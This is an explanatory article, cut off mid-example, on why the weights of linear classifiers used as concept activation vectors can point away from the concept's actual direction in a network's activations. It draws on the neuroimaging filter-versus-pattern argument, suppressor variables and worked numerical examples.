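# Filter and pattern concept vectors: why a linear classifier's weights can point away from the concept

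## Concept vectors and the linear classifiers that produce them

A concept vector is a direction inside a neural network that stands for something a person can name, such as stripes, the colour red, or a band-aid in a photograph of skin. Researchers use these vectors to find out whether a network represents a concept, how strongly the concept affects a prediction, and whether they can remove it. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) introduced the method for image classifiers in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* and named the vectors concept activation vectors, or CAVs. They wanted to explain predictions in words people already use. The usual tools of the time produced heat maps showing which pixels the output was sensitive to, and viewers had to guess what the network had detected there.

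To get a CAV, Kim and colleagues trained a linear classifier to tell examples of the concept from other examples, then used the classifier's weights as the vector. Most later work does the same. The weights are good at separating the two kinds of example, but they may not point in the direction the network's activations move when the concept appears. Researchers disagree about how much this matters.

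### Activations and directions

A neural network computes its output in layers, each of which turns the previous layer's numbers into new ones. The full list of numbers a layer computes for one input is that input's activation at that layer. In many image networks, a layer's output is a block with a width, a height and a number of channels. Kim and colleagues flatten this block into a single list of width × height × channels numbers.

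The list gives the coordinates of a point, so each input corresponds to a point in a space with one dimension per entry, called the layer's activation space. Choosing a layer also divides the network into a lower part, which turns an image into a point, and an upper part, which turns that point into an output, such as the score for "zebra". A researcher can therefore move the point directly and see how the zebra score changes, without changing the image or retraining the network.

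A direction is a vector with as many entries as the activation, and each entry specifies how much to change the corresponding number. For example, a direction might raise the fifth number a little, lower the twelfth by twice as much, and leave the rest unchanged. Researchers often rescale the vector to length one because they care mostly about where it points.

The idea that a concept corresponds to a direction is an assumption, called the linear representation hypothesis. Researchers writing on the Transformer Circuits Thread relied on it when they searched the language model Claude 3 Sonnet for meaningful features. According to Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas (2025), in *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence*, the main evidence for it is that simple linear classifiers work so well on the activations of deep networks. Their success shows that a flat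 boundary in activation space can separate inputs with a concept from inputs without it. But many different boundaries may do that about equally well, so the success of one doesn't show that its direction is the concept's.

### How a classifier yields a concept vector

In Kim and colleagues' running example, an analyst wants a vector for stripes in a network that recognises zebras. The analyst gathers a set of photographs of striped things and a set of random photographs. Neither set has to come from the network's training data, and both can be small. For the dumbbell class, Kim and colleagues collected 30 pictures per concept from an image search engine. The analyst then runs both sets through the network, records each picture's activation at one layer, and fits a linear classifier to those activations.

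A linear classifier multiplies each entry of the activation with a weight, adds up the products and adds a constant. With **a** for the activation, **w** for the weights and b for the constant, it computes

**w** · **a** + b

and predicts "striped" if the result is above zero. The points where the result is exactly zero form a flat boundary: a line in two dimensions, a plane in three, a hyperplane in more. The weight vector **w** stands at right angles to that boundary and points to the striped side. Kim and colleagues take **w** as the concept vector.

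*Navigating Neural Space* (Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) compares four procedures for fitting **w**. In the descriptions below, t is +1 for a striped picture and −1 for any other. The support vector machine, the most common choice, finds the boundary with the widest margin on either side. Its loss for each example is max(0, 1 − t(**w** · **a** + b)), which is zero for examples far enough on the correct side of the boundary, and it adds a penalty on the length of **w**. Logistic regression converts **w** · **a** + b into a probability and finds the weights that make the observed labels most likely. Ridge regression treats the labels as plain numbers and minimises the squared difference between t and **w** · **a** + b, with a penalty on the length of **w**. Lasso regression minimises the same squared difference but penalises the sum of the absolute values of the weights, which pushes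 many of them to zero.

All four measure how well **w** predicts the label, apart from the penalties that keep the weights small. None contains a term for how the activation changes when stripes appear.

In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) put the usual accuracy of these linear classifiers at 80 to 95 percent. Accuracy also varies by layer. Kim and colleagues found that colours were easy to separate throughout a network, while accuracy for objects and people rose towards the output.

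The vector also depends on the negative (non-concept) examples. In a skin-cancer example from Nicolson and colleagues, the choice of negatives substantially affected what the CAV meant. Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025), in *Concept Activation Vectors*, warn that researchers choose these examples rather arbitrarily, although the vector can depend on them strongly. Kim and colleagues had already used this dependence to make vectors more specific. If the negatives are dotted and meshed textures, for example, the classifier has to separate stripes from other textures.

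The method has since spread to language models. *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* (2026) describes a common version, in which researchers label prompts by whether the concept is active in them, fit a linear or logistic regression to the activations, and use the normalised weights as the concept vector. For one of its concepts, fear of marriage, the positive prompts begin by asking the model to play someone with that fear. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) uses linear classifiers of this kind to measure how much sentences relate to environmental, social and governance matters.

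Fitting a logistic regression guarantees only that its weight vector helps to predict a label. Some descriptions of the method claim more in passing. *Robust Semantic Interpretability* (2021), for example, calls the vector "the model's representation of our concept".

### Two clouds of points

Suppose a layer has only two neurons. Each photograph is then a dot on a plane, with the first neuron's value on the horizontal axis and the second's on the vertical axis. The striped photographs form one cloud of dots and the other photographs form another. The centre of each cloud is its mean, the average of each coordinate. If the mean is (0, 0) for the photographs without stripes and (2, 0) for the striped ones, then stripes raise the first neuron's value by 2 on average and don't change the second's average.

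The covariance of two neurons is the average product of their activations' deviations from their means. It is positive if the neurons tend to rise and fall together, negative if one tends to rise as the other falls, and zero if there is neither tendency. A covariance matrix lists the covariance of every pair of neurons and the variance, or spread, of each neuron. Together these describe the shape of the cloud of activations. For two neurons, equal variances and zero covariance give a round cloud, while a positive covariance stretches the cloud into an ellipse that tilts up to the right.

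With round clouds of the same size, the best dividing line is vertical, and the weight vector points right, the direction in which stripes move the dots. If each cloud is instead normally distributed with a variance of 1 for each neuron and a covariance of 0.8 between them, both clouds become tilted ellipses. Their centres stay the same, and stripes still affect only the first neuron. But the best dividing line now tilts with the ellipses, and the weight vector, perpendicular to that line, has weights in the ratio 1 to −0.8. The classifier gives the second neuron a large negative weight, even though stripes don't affect it, because subtracting its activity cancels variation that the two neurons share.

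Cosine similarity measures the mismatch by comparing the directions of two vectors, ignoring their lengths. It is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles, and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The cosine similarity between the weights (1, −0.8) and the horizontal direction (1, 0) is 0.78, which means the angle between them is about 39 degrees.

The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC) measures how well a vector separates the two sets. Each photograph's score is the dot product of its activation and the vector. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen striped photograph scores higher than a randomly chosen photograph without stripes, so 1 is perfect separation and 0.5 is guessing. It depends only on the order of the scores, so the constant b and the length of the vector don't affect it. In the leaning clouds,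 the tilted weights reach an AUC of 0.99, while the horizontal direction, which is exactly the direction in which stripes move the dots, reaches 0.92.

Pahde and colleagues use the same two measures, cosine similarity with a known concept direction and AUC, to judge concept vectors in real networks. A vector can score well on one measure and poorly on the other.

### Concept sensitivity and the TCAV score

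A concept can be present in the activations without affecting the output. In *α-TCAV* (Schnoor, Said and colleagues, 2026), the classifier's accuracy indicates whether the network encodes the concept, while the concept sensitivity indicates whether the prediction uses it.

Concept sensitivity starts from a gradient. For one photograph, the gradient lists how fast the zebra score rises as each entry of the activation rises. Multiply it entry by entry with the concept vector **v** and add up the products:

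sensitivity = gradient · **v**

The result is the rate at which the zebra score changes when the activation moves slightly along **v**. Suppose the gradient in the two-neuron layer is (2, −1). A concept vector of (1, 0) then gives a sensitivity of 2, while (0.6, 0.8) gives 0.4 and (0, 1) gives −1. The network and the photograph are the same in all three cases, so an error in the vector's direction alone can change the sensitivity from strongly positive to negative.

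Kim and colleagues combine many such sensitivities into one number, the TCAV score (for "testing with CAVs"). They define it as the share of inputs of a class, here photographs of zebras, whose sensitivity is positive. Pahde and colleagues instead take the share over the examples that contain the concept, which suits their comparison of different vectors. In both versions, a score near 1 means that the concept nearly always raises the prediction, a score near 0 means that it nearly always lowers it, and a score of 0.5 means that it has no influence in either direction.

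Even a set of random images yields a vector, so Kim and colleagues added a statistical test. They retrain the classifier many times, typically 500, against new batches of random examples, and keep a concept only if its scores differ significantly from 0.5.

The score depends only on the signs of the sensitivities, not their sizes. Schnoor and colleagues show in *α-TCAV* that this can make the score unstable for weak concepts. If the sensitivities are close to zero, a small change in the vector flips the signs of many of them, and collecting more examples stabilizes the vector but not necessarily the score. (If the sensitivities were all exactly zero, the score would be 0, since only positive values count.) They replace the yes-or-no count with a smooth one, in which a sensitivity near zero contributes about one half.

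Kim and colleagues tested their TCAV score against an approximate ground truth. They trained four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions written into the image, and varied how often the captions were wrong. They used each network's accuracy on pictures without captions to estimate how much it relied on the image rather than the caption. The networks relied mainly on the image for cabs regardless of the caption error rate, but for cucumbers their reliance depended on that rate. The TCAV scores tracked both patterns. Weight vectors can evidently be good enough to rank two very different concepts. The experiment did not separately measure the concept's direction, so it could not show how far off the vectors were.

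### Separating the sets or following the change

Besides measuring sensitivity, people use concept vectors to detect concepts and to remove them. Detecting a concept requires only the inner product of the activation and the concept vector. Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of neckties by their similarity to a vector for "model women", and the top three all showed women in neckties. Post-hoc concept bottleneck models convert an activation into a set of concept scores, and a simple classifier makes the final prediction from those scores.

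Removing a concept matters when a network has learned a shortcut. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) cites a pneumonia detector for chest X-rays that relied on hospital-specific markers rather than on the lungs. A family of methods called Class Artifact Compensation (ClArC) represents such an artifact by a concept vector. One of these methods projects the artifact's direction out of the activations. Another, Right Reason ClArC, retrains the network with a penalty on its squared sensitivity to the artifact.

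A detector uses the concept vector to compute a score from an activation. Sensitivity tests and concept removal use it to change the activation, either by taking a small step along the vector or by removing the component along it. One might therefore want a vector that separates the two sets of examples as well as possible, or one that follows the change the concept makes. For the leaning clouds, no single vector does both. The literature calls the first a filter, meaning the weight vector that a classifier applies to an activation, and the second a pattern, meaning the direction in which activations change when the concept is present.

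Kim and colleagues' method uses the filter, the vector that best separates activations with the concept from those without it. Pahde and colleagues favour the pattern, which for yes-or-no labels is the mean activation with the concept minus the mean activation without it. Newer methods such as *ConEx* (2026) and *E-TCAV* (2026) build their vectors the same way. Doumanoglou and colleagues keep both as a pair, using the filter to find where in an image a concept is present and the pattern to test how the prediction responds when the concept varies.

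## Why a classifier's weights partly cancel noise

The distinction between filter and pattern comes from neuroimaging. An electroencephalogram (EEG) records voltages at electrodes on the scalp, and functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) records a blood-flow response in small cubes of brain tissue called voxels. Researchers often train a linear classifier on such recordings, for example to tell whether a person is imagining moving their left or right hand. Many read the weights as a map of the brain and took a large weight to mean that the corresponding place was involved in the task.

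*On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) showed that the weights in this map can be large where the activity of interest is absent and small where it is present. This doesn't matter for a device that lets a paralysed patient communicate, because the device only has to recognise the patient's mental state accurately. But a surgeon deciding which tissue to remove needs to know where a brain function is located, and could cut in the wrong place by relying on classifier weights.

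The argument applies to linear models in general, so it also applies to concept vectors. Haufe and colleagues use "channels" to mean electrodes, voxels or any other measured features. For a concept vector, the channels are neurons, and the concept label replaces the experimental condition.

### Subtracting a heartbeat

Suppose one channel records the signal s, say a brain response, mixed with a strong distractor d, say the heartbeat. A second channel records only the heartbeat:

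x₁ = s + d

x₂ = d

The heartbeat obscures the signal in the first channel, and the second channel contains no signal. But subtracting the second channel from the first cancels the heartbeat (x₁ − x₂ = s), so a classifier with weights (1, −1) recovers the signal perfectly. The weights are equal in size, although only the first channel contains the signal. The signal's pattern is (1, 0), which is 45 degrees away from the weights. According to Haufe and colleagues, the two nonzero weights show only that the signal is in at least one of the channels.

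The channels can also be moments in time. For example, a classifier might separate recordings of responses to a stimulus from recordings of baseline activity, using brain activity before and after the stimulus as its two features. The difference between these features should be highly informative, so both may get large weights. Someone reading the weights might then conclude that the activity before the stimulus contained information about it.

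In *Recipes for the linear analysis of EEG*, Parra, Spence and colleagues (2005) had already used this subtraction to explain why it helps to combine electrodes. Their equations and weights were the same, but with a second brain process instead of the heartbeat. They also described a case where both electrodes record the signal, each with its own independent noise, so x₁ = s + n₁ and x₂ = s + n₂. The weights (1, 1) then add the two copies of the signal while the noises partly cancel, which doubles the ratio of signal power to noise power.

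A later example has the same weights for a different reason. In *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026) set x₁ = y − x₂, where y is the label and x₂ is independent of it. Since x₁ + x₂ = y, the best weights are (1, 1). In Parra and colleagues' case both channels carry the signal, while here the second channel only cancels a disturbance in the first. Because the weights are identical, one has to know how the channels vary together to tell the two cases apart.

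### An example with correlated noise

Noise in one channel is seldom an exact copy of noise in another. In a second example from Haufe and colleagues, the noise in the two channels is merely correlated. The classes have means (1.5, 0) and (−1.5, 0), so they differ by 3 in the first channel and not at all in the second. Both are normally distributed with the same noise covariance matrix:

Σ = [1.02, −0.30; −0.30, 0.15]

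The semicolon separates the rows. The noise has a variance of 1.02 in the first channel and 0.15 in the second, with a covariance of −0.30 between them.

For two classes like these, no classifier makes fewer errors on average than linear discriminant analysis (LDA). Its weights are the inverse of the covariance matrix times the difference between the class means **μ**₊ and **μ**₋:

**w** = Σ⁻¹(**μ**₊ − **μ**₋)

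The determinant of Σ is 1.02 × 0.15 − 0.30² = 0.063, so its inverse is

Σ⁻¹ = (1/0.063) × [0.15, 0.30; 0.30, 1.02]

Multiplying this by the mean difference (3, 0) gives (0.45, 0.90)/0.063, or about (7.1, 14.3). The channel with no information about the class gets twice the weight of the channel that has all of it, and the weight vector is 63 degrees away from the direction of the signal.

To see why the ratio is exactly 2, fix the first weight at 1 and call the second k. The gap between the class means of the weighted sum is 3 for any k, because the second channel adds nothing to it. The noise variance of the weighted sum is

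1.02 − 0.60k + 0.15k²

This is 1.02 if the classifier ignores the second channel (k = 0), and it falls to its minimum of 0.42 at k = 2. So the best second weight depends only on the noise. It is the negative of the covariance divided by the second channel's variance, which is 0.30/0.15 = 2.

Haufe and colleagues measured how well each score separates the classes by correlating it with the class label. The correlation was 0.83 for the first channel alone and 0.04 for the second, which is zero apart from sampling error. The LDA score, which combines the two channels, had a correlation of 0.92, so the second channel improves the separation even though it is useless alone.

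Multiplying the weights (1, 2) by the covariance matrix brings back the direction of the signal:

1.02 × 1 − 0.30 × 2 = 0.42

−0.30 × 1 + 0.15 × 2 = 0

The result, (0.42, 0), points along (1, 0) because multiplying by Σ undoes the multiplication by Σ⁻¹ and leaves the mean difference.

The example shows that an optimal classifier's weights can point 63 degrees away from the signal, and that more data or a better fitting procedure would not bring them closer. It can't show how large the angle usually is, because Haufe and colleagues picked the covariance matrix to produce the weights (1, 2).

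### Amplifying the signal and suppressing the rest

A filter has to amplify the signal and suppress everything else. If it only had to amplify the signal, the best filter would be the pattern. To suppress noise, it should be as close as possible to perpendicular to the directions in which the noise is strongest, because changes perpendicular to the weights don't affect the weighted sum.

In the example, the noise varies most along the direction (1, −0.31), which is only 17 degrees from the signal. Using the pattern as the weights would therefore let most of this noise through. The LDA weights are 81 degrees from the noise direction and block nearly all of it. Turning them to 90 degrees would block the rest, but the loss of signal would outweigh the reduction in noise.

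Before Haufe and colleagues' article, Blankertz, Lemm and colleagues, in *Single-Trial Analysis and Classification of ERP Components*, made the same point for two sources without noise. (An ERP, or event-related potential, is the brain's voltage response to an event such as a flash.) Let source s₁ have the pattern **a**₁ and source s₂ the pattern **a**₂, so that the electrodes record **x** = **a**₁s₁ + **a**₂s₂. Applying a filter **w** gives

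**w** · **x** = (**w** · **a**₁)s₁ + (**w** · **a**₂)s₂

To recover s₁, the second product must be zero and the first positive. If the two patterns are perpendicular, the filter **w** can equal the pattern **a**₁. Otherwise, the filter must turn away from **a**₁ until it is perpendicular to **a**₂. The best filter for one source therefore depends on the patterns of the others, so a new source of interference can change the filter even if the source of interest stays the same.

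### Forward and backward models

Haufe and colleagues put the examples into a general form by distinguishing two kinds of model. A forward model expresses the data as a function of the underlying signals. In the linear case it is

**x** = A**s** + **ε**

where **x** lists the values of all the channels, **s** lists the signals (also called factors), and **ε** is whatever the signals leave unexplained. Each column of the matrix A is the pattern of one signal. Its entries give the strength and sign with which that signal appears in each channel. The example with correlated noise follows a forward model with a single signal, the class label, coded as 1/2 or −1/2. Its pattern is (3, 0), the difference between the class means.

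For EEG, the linear forward model describes the physics, because electrical potentials from different parts of the brain add up at each electrode. For fMRI, it rests on the assumption that each measurement is a sum of the activities of several processes. The model is also an assumption for a network's activations, since no such physics applies to them.

A backward model recovers the signals as a function of the data:

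Wᵀ**x** = **ŝ**

The hat marks an estimate. Each column of W is a filter, and its dot product with the data estimates one signal. The superscript T turns the columns of W into rows so that the multiplication works. A linear classifier is a backward model whose only filter is its weight vector. Its estimate is the score before the constant is added.

A forward model multiplies the signal by a vector to produce the data, while a backward model multiplies the data by a vector to produce the signal. Both vectors have one entry per channel and can be drawn on the same map of the scalp, so they are easy to confuse, but they generally need not look alike.

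### From the filter back to the pattern

A researcher who has only a trained classifier can still compute a pattern from it. Haufe and colleagues prove that every linear backward model with linearly independent factors has exactly one corresponding forward model, with the patterns

A = Σₓ W Σŝ⁻¹

Σₓ is the covariance matrix of the data, including both signal and noise, and Σŝ is the covariance matrix of the extracted factors. The last term matters if a model extracts several correlated factors. With a single factor, it is a number and affects only the length of the pattern.

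The single-factor case has a short derivation. Subtract the means, write the data as **x** = **a**ŝ + **ε**, multiply both sides by ŝ and average over all observations:

Cov[**x**, ŝ] = **a** Var(ŝ) + Cov[**ε**, ŝ]

The theorem assumes that the remaining noise **ε** is uncorrelated with the extracted factor, so the last term is zero and **a** = Cov[**x**, ŝ]/Var(ŝ). Because ŝ is itself the weighted sum **w** · **x**, its covariance with the data is Σₓ**w**. The pattern therefore has the direction

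**a** ∝ Σₓ**w** = Cov[**x**, ŝ]

Each entry is the covariance of one channel with the classifier's output. Fitting a regression line to predict each channel from the output would give the same values up to a common factor. Haufe and colleagues credit Parra and colleagues with proposing this regression.

In the example with correlated noise, the class difference adds 1.5² = 2.25 to the variance of the first channel, raising it from 1.02 in Σ to 3.27 in Σₓ. Multiplying Σₓ by the weights (1, 2) gives (2.67, 0). Dividing this by the variance of the output, which is also 2.67, gives the pattern (1, 0). This means that when the output rises by 1, on average the first channel rises by 1 and the second does not change.

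If the labels are known, they can replace ŝ in the covariance. For LDA and other least-squares classifiers, this gives exactly the same direction as using ŝ, and for two classes that direction is the difference between the class means. The two directions match only approximately for classifiers with a penalty on the weights or a different loss, such as the support vector machines and logistic regressions that most concept vectors come from. For these classifiers, a pattern computed from ŝ still depends somewhat on the trained classifier.

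Haufe and colleagues show that the formula for A guarantees the assumption about **ε**, so it does not depend on how the brain works. Whatever part of the data varies linearly with ŝ goes into **a**ŝ, and **ε** is the remainder. However, ŝ may still be a poor estimate of the signal. Suppose the classifier in the example used only the first channel, with weights (1, 0). The formula would then give a pattern proportional to (3.27, −0.30), or (1, −0.09). The second channel has a small entry although it contains no signal, because its noise is correlated with the noise left in the output. Haufe and colleagues therefore advise checking how accurately a classifier predicts new data before interpreting its pattern.

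A distractor that is correlated with the label can be a problem even when the classifier is highly accurate. Suppose the label has a variance of 1 and raises one electrode by 1 unit, while a second electrode picks up an artifact with a standard deviation of 20 units and a correlation of only 0.1 with the label. The covariance with the label is 1 at the first electrode and 2 at the second, so the class mean difference is larger at the second electrode. Haufe and colleagues acknowledge this problem but regard such a pattern as technically correct, since the second electrode does vary with the label. They suggest looking at correlations instead of covariances when the artifact is not of interest. They add that filters can't reliably separate correlated processes either, and may also put large weights on channels unrelated to any process of interest.

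### Reading the size and sign of a weight

The filter and pattern point in the same direction if the channels are uncorrelated and have equal variance, because the covariance matrix is then a multiple of the identity matrix, and multiplying by it changes a vector's length but not its direction. Blankertz and colleagues trained a classifier on responses to flashing symbols and mapped its weights across the scalp. When they assumed that the electrodes were uncorrelated and equally noisy, the weights formed a smooth patch over the centre of the head, identical to the difference between the two average responses. When they used the estimated covariance instead, the weights formed an intricate map, with substantial weights at the back of the head, an area that did not contribute to the response.

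If the channels are uncorrelated but differ in variance, each entry of the pattern is the weight times that channel's variance, so the filter and pattern have the same signs and zeros but different proportions. Even with correlated noise, the two can point in the same direction if the signal lies along an axis of the noise ellipse. Haufe and colleagues say that channels in real neuroimaging data are hardly ever uncorrelated, and they found visible differences between filters and patterns in simulations and in EEG and fMRI recordings.

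Once the channels are correlated, neither the size nor the sign of a weight indicates where the signal is. Suppose a signal raises the first channel by 1 and the second by 0.5, and the noise in each has a variance of 1. The best weights depend on the correlation of the noise:

| Correlation of the noise | Pattern | Best weights, with the first set to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0.5) | (1, 0.5) |
| 0.5 | (1, 0.5) | (1, 0) |
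| 0.8 | (1, 0.5) | (1, −0.5) |

In the second row, a channel that contains the signal has zero weight, and in the third, a channel that the signal raises has a negative weight. Someone who used the third row's weights as the direction of a concept would lower the second neuron to add the concept, even though the concept raises it. Penalties that shrink weights or set many of them to zero don't solve the problem, because a filter with few nonzero weights can extract a signal that is spread over many channels.

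### Suppressor variables

Statisticians call features like the second channel suppressors. In 1941 Horst noticed that a variable uncorrelated with an outcome can still improve predictions of it if the variable is correlated with another predictor. He chose the name because such a variable suppresses irrelevant variance in the other predictor.

The effect follows from the standard formula for a regression with two predictors, which *Simpson's Paradox, Lord's Paradox, and Suppression Effects are the same phenomenon* uses to explain suppression to medical researchers. If both predictors and the outcome have a variance of 1, the second predictor's weight is

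β₂ = (r_y2 − r₁₂ r_y1)/(1 − r₁₂²)

where r_y1 and r_y2 are the predictors' correlations with the outcome and r₁₂ is their correlation with each other. Setting r_y2 to zero removes the first term in the numerator, but the second remains. The weight is zero only if the predictors are uncorrelated or the first one is useless too.

In the example with correlated noise, r_y1 is 0.83 and r₁₂ is −0.43 over both classes together, so the formula gives weights of 1.02 and 0.44. With the second channel added, the regression explains 84 percent of the label's variance instead of 69 percent. Even the ranking of the two weights depends on the units of measurement. The suppressor had twice the informative channel's weight in the original units, but has less than half of it in these standardised units.

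Haufe, Wilming and colleagues give a medical example. Suppose a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age, while normal blood pressure rises with age. A high reading is then stronger evidence of the disease in a young person than in an old one, so a model that predicts the disease has to correct for age. A linear model does this with a negative weight on age. Someone reading the weights might conclude that old age protects against the disease, even though the two are unrelated. They suggest that lighting, weather or an object partly hiding the target could be suppressors in image classification.

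A suppressor is independent of the outcome and becomes informative only once the value of another feature is known. The heartbeat channel alone carries no information about the brain response, but the two channels together determine it completely. A confounder, by contrast, influences both the outcome and another feature, so it carries information about the outcome. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) uses watermarks in photographs as an example of a confounder. A classifier that relies on a watermark may fail on new photographs without one.

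Blankertz and colleagues used a simulation to show how much a suppressor can help. They generated data for two electrodes near the top of the head, from which a classifier could separate two classes with 15 percent error. They then simulated a rhythm at the back of the head, unrelated to the classes, and let it spread to the two electrodes at 0.4 and 0.2 of its strength. The error rose to 37 percent. When they added a third electrode at the back of the head, the error fell to 16 percent, although a classifier could not separate the classes using that electrode alone.

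Wilming and colleagues derived the best weights for any case with two channels in which the second is a suppressor. If the noise has standard deviations s₁ and s₂ and correlation c, the weights are in the ratio

1 : −c s₁/s₂

For the leaning clouds, with equal variances and a correlation of 0.8, the weights are in the ratio 1 to −0.8. If the suppressor's noise is small enough, its weight can be arbitrarily large compared with the other. Multiplying the weights by the noise covariance gives the suppressor an entry of zero for any values of c, s₁ and s₂.

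The suppressor's weight correctly describes how the classifier responds to the second channel. If someone changes only that channel and holds the first fixed, the output changes by exactly the amount the weight implies. Haufe and colleagues also stressed that large weights on channels without signal do not mean the model is badly fitted, since the classifier needs them to remove the noise. The weight is misleading if it is used to judge whether the channel is related to the label. Wilming and colleagues count a feature as important only if it is statistically associated with the label, and the weights fail this test, although the pattern passes it.

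## The case for the pattern: concept vectors from class mean differences

Haufe and colleagues' argument covers linear models. A deep network isn't linear, but each of its neurons computes a weighted sum before applying a nonlinear function. Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues used this in *Learning how to explain neural networks* (2017) to extend the argument to deep networks, one neuron at a time. Their co-authors included Sven Dähne, who had co-written the neuroimaging article, and Been Kim, who introduced CAVs the same year.

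Some methods explain a network's output with a picture that shows which parts of an image led to it. Most of them send the output backwards through the network's weights, much like computing a gradient. Kindermans and colleagues argued that such a method should at least give the right answer for the simplest network, a single linear neuron, before anyone applies it to a network with millions of weights. They showed that three popular methods, DeConvNet, Guided BackProp and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), fail this test.

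### What a gradient follows

*Learning how to explain neural networks: PatternNet and PatternAttribution* uses a test case that is mathematically the same as the heartbeat example. A signal y enters along (1, 0), a distractor of random size ε enters along (1, 1), and the weights are again (1, −1). The gradient of a linear neuron is its weight vector, so a picture drawn from the gradient gives both inputs equal prominence, even though the signal enters only through the first.

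Kindermans and colleagues then asked what happens to the weights when the two directions change. If the distractor moves to (1, 2), the weights become (1, −0.5), because they must stay perpendicular to it. If the distractor stays at (1, 1) and the signal moves to (1, 0.5), the weights become (2, −2), which is longer than the original weights but points the same way. In this example, the distractor alone determines the line the weight vector lies along, and the signal affects only the vector's length and sign. With more inputs, the signal also has some effect on the direction, but Kindermans and colleagues conclude that distractors largely determine where the weights point.

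The filter and pattern point in the same direction when the noise is uncorrelated and equally strong in every input. Gradients therefore mislead only if the neurons of trained networks have structured distractors to cancel, and we can test whether they do.

### Estimating a neuron's signal

The test needs a way to score a guess about the signal without knowing the true signal. Take any vector **u** that isn't perpendicular to the weights, and rescale it so that **w** · **u** = 1. The neuron then returns y for the input **u**y, so infinitely many guesses are consistent with the weights. Kindermans and colleagues therefore look at the remainder. They subtract the guess from the input and find the weighted sum of what is left that correlates best with y. If the guess captured the whole signal, only the distractor remains and the correlation is zero. Their score is

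ρ = 1 − (highest correlation of y with any weighted sum of the remainder)

In the example, a guess along the weights is (1, −1)y/2. Subtracting it from the input (y + ε, ε) leaves y/2 + ε in both entries. If y and ε have equal variance, this remainder has a correlation of 0.45 with y, so ρ is 0.55. A guess along the pattern, (1, 0)y, leaves only ε in both entries, so ρ is 1.

For the remainder to be uncorrelated with y, the guess must have the same covariance with y as the input does. If the guess is a fixed direction **a** times y, only one direction meets this condition:

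**a** = Cov[**x**, y]/Var(y)

This is Haufe and colleagues' formula, reached from a different starting point.

Many neurons also pass their weighted sum through a rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces negative values with zero. Their weights only have to cancel the distractors for inputs that make the sum positive. Kindermans and colleagues therefore fit two patterns per neuron, one for inputs with a positive sum and one for the rest. Their method PatternNet sends the output backwards with patterns in place of the weights, which gives a picture of the signal. PatternAttribution instead uses each weight times the matching pattern entry, which gives a heat map of contributions. In the example, PatternAttribution assigns y to the first input and zero to the second. LRP multiplies the weights by the raw input and gets y + ε and −ε, which add up to y but both include the distractor ε.

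Kindermans and colleagues ran the test on VGG-16, an image classifier with 13 convolutional layers and 3 dense ones. In the first layer, guesses along the weights removed some of the correlation, but in higher layers they did little better than guesses along random directions. The patterns did much better throughout. The comparison gives the patterns an advantage, because Kindermans and colleagues derived them from the same criterion that the test measures. They did, however, compute the scores on 50,000 images they had not used for fitting. The weights' low scores are more telling, because they suggest that trained neurons do have structured distractors to cancel.

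A second test used whole heat maps. Kindermans and colleagues cut each image into patches of 9 by 9 pixels, blanked out up to 100 of them in the order the heat map ranked them, and measured how fast the network's confidence fell. It fell fastest, by a wide margin, for the version with two patterns per neuron. The version with one linear pattern did better than a random order but worse than the weights. *Investigating the influence of noise and distractors* (Kindermans, Müller and colleagues, 2016) describes an earlier trial on handwritten digits, which also had mixed results. Noise disturbed the pattern-based heat maps less than those of LRP, but the pattern-based maps marked the black area beside a digit as more important than the digit.

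Concept vectors use the single linear pattern. Its poor result in heat maps doesn't transfer directly to concept vectors, because a heat map chains patterns through every layer, while a concept vector applies one pattern at a single layer. But the result does show that, in a nonlinear network, a formula that is exact for linear data can do worse than the weights.

### Predicting the label or predicting the activations

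Pahde and colleagues applied the idea to concepts by replacing the neuron's output y with the concept label. They called the resulting vector a pattern-CAV.

They describe the filter and the pattern as two regressions that run in opposite directions. Let each row of the matrix A be the activation of one example, and let **t** list the labels. The filter comes from predicting the labels from the activations, and the pattern from predicting the activations from the labels:

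filter: **t** ≈ A**h** + b

pattern: A ≈ **t** **h**ᵀ + **b**

In the first regression, all the neurons jointly predict one label, so each neuron's weight depends on the others. This is how a suppressor gets a nonzero weight. The second regression splits into a separate problem for each neuron, with the label as the only predictor. Adding or removing other neurons can't change a neuron's entry, so a suppressor's entry stays at zero.

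For a single neuron with activations aᵢ, the task is to minimise the sum of (aᵢ − h tᵢ − b)² over the examples. Setting the derivative with respect to b to zero gives b = ā − h t̄, where the bars denote means. Substituting this and setting the derivative with respect to h to zero gives

h = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(tᵢ − t̄) / Σ(tᵢ − t̄)² = Cov[a, t]/Var(t)

Now let the label be 1 for examples with the concept and 0 for the others. Call the share of examples with the concept p, and the neuron's mean activation m₊ with the concept and m₋ without it. The mean label is then p, and its variance is p(1 − p). The neuron's overall mean is

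ā = p m₊ + (1 − p) m₋

The average of a times t is p m₊, because examples without the concept contribute zero. The covariance is this average minus the product of the two means:

Cov[a, t] = p m₊ − p ā = p(1 − p)(m₊ − m₋)

Dividing by the variance p(1 − p) leaves

h = m₊ − m₋

Doing this for every neuron gives the class mean difference. Pahde and colleagues use labels of +1 and −1 in their main text, which halves the vector's length without changing its direction. Because p cancels, 30 striped photographs and 500 random ones give the same vector on average as two sets of equal size. The covariance formula also works for concepts that vary by degree, such as brightness, where there are no class means to subtract.

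### Turning the distractor

Pahde and colleagues use a toy experiment with two neurons to show how the vectors respond to distractors. The concept adds (1, 0) to the activation. Each neuron also has independent noise, and a distractor varies along a line that they rotate. Suppose the independent noise has a variance of 0.1 and the distractor has a variance of 1 along the diagonal, at 45 degrees to the signal. The distractor adds 0.5 to each neuron's variance and 0.5 to their covariance, so the noise covariance matrix is

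Σ = [0.6, 0.5; 0.5, 0.6]

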